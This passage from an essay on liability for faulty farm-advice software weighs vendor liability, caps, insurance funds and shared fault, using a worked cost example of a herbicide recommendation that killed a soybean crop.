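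The withdrawal probably matters little to the soybean grower, who can easily show that the recommendation led to the spray and the spray killed the crop. The grower's main difficulty is proving carelessness, and the presumption would have applied only once the grower had proved it. The presumption might have been more useful to a farmer who had evidence of poor testing but couldn't connect it to a particular yield estimate.

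### Who should pay for bad advice

The argument for putting liability on vendors is mostly about prevention. A vendor can correct an error once for all its customers, while each farmer would have to discover it separately. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers like the soybean grower. It could spend $150,000 a year, or $15 a farm, on a system that checks every recommendation against the product label. The system would reduce the yearly risk of a ruinous recommendation from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for each farm:

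saving to the farmer = (0.001 − 0.0001) × $40,000 = $36 a year

The check is worth more than twice its cost. But with a $100 cap, it reduces the vendor's expected payouts by only 9 cents a farm. The vendor might still install it to protect its reputation, though that incentive is weak if farmers can't tell bad advice from bad weather. If the vendor were liable for the full $40,000, the check would save it more than the check costs.

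In this example, full liability would raise the price by about $19 a farm, or 2.4 percent: $15 for the check and $4 for the remaining claims. Most farmers would probably accept that. But free apps like Plantix would have to start charging or stop recommending products. Lawsuits would add costs that the calculation leaves out.

A larger problem, as with nitrogen guarantees, is that the claims can all arrive in one season. If one faulty update killed the crops of 2 percent of the vendor's customers, the claims would come to $8 million, equal to its annual revenue. A small company would go bankrupt and leave most of those farmers unpaid. A company the size of BASF would survive, so strict rules without compulsory insurance would favour the largest vendors. The EU directive offers small software firms limited relief by letting manufacturers that build in their software agree not to pass claims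 on to them.

Liability can also hold back innovation, as the Hangzhou court feared, or make companies withdraw products, as has happened with pesticides. Vegetable growers often have few herbicides to choose from, partly because one damaged field of a valuable crop can cost a manufacturer more than it earns from the whole market. Syngenta allows some vegetable growers to use its herbicide Dual Magnum only if they first waive claims for crop damage. Software vendors would probably react similarly, by refusing to answer questions about minor crops or demanding waivers. A refusal is sometimes better for the farmer, though, and Mr Wu would have been better off if the app had recommended nothing for his sesame.

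Reducing compensation for farmers who ignore obvious warnings, as most US states and the EU directive allow, preserves their incentive to check while still giving the vendor a reason to improve its software. The argument for leaving the whole loss with farmers is that they make the final decision and know their own fields. Reading a label takes a few minutes and prevents the error in the example, and full compensation would bring back moral hazard. These are reasons to reduce a farmer's compensation when warnings were ignored, but they don't justify making farmers bear every loss.

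Farmers also can't check every recommendation. They can compare a herbicide recommendation with the label, but they can't tell by looking at a field in April that a nitrogen rate is 40 kilograms too low. I think vendors should bear most of the loss when their testing could have found an error and the farmer couldn't reasonably have noticed it. When the label contradicts the recommendation, the vendor and the farmer should share the loss. If the vendor tested the model carefully and the season turned out differently than predicted, there is little reason to make the vendor pay, because more care wouldn't have prevented the loss.

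Insurance is better suited to those last losses. A shared fund could pay farmers quickly without a dispute over fault, and a small levy on each subscription could finance it. But a flat levy charges careful and careless vendors the same. An insurer could instead base each vendor's premium on how its software performs in adversarial tests. Premiums based on claims alone would adjust too slowly, since a ruinous error may be rare and appear only after a vendor has thousands of users.

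Vendors may accept more risk when they also control the work. In 2019 BASF launched xarvio Healthy Fields, a service in which a contractor carried out the app's crop protection plan. According to AgroPages' *BASF presents xarvio Digital Farming Solutions*, BASF promised compensation if disease damaged more of the leaves than a limit agreed with the farmer in advance. This avoids much of the dispute over whether the farmer followed the advice properly, and leaf damage is easier to measure than lost yield. Like the yield guarantees for nitrogen, the promise covers a defined result under agreed conditions, and the farmer has to let the vendor's contractor do the spraying.
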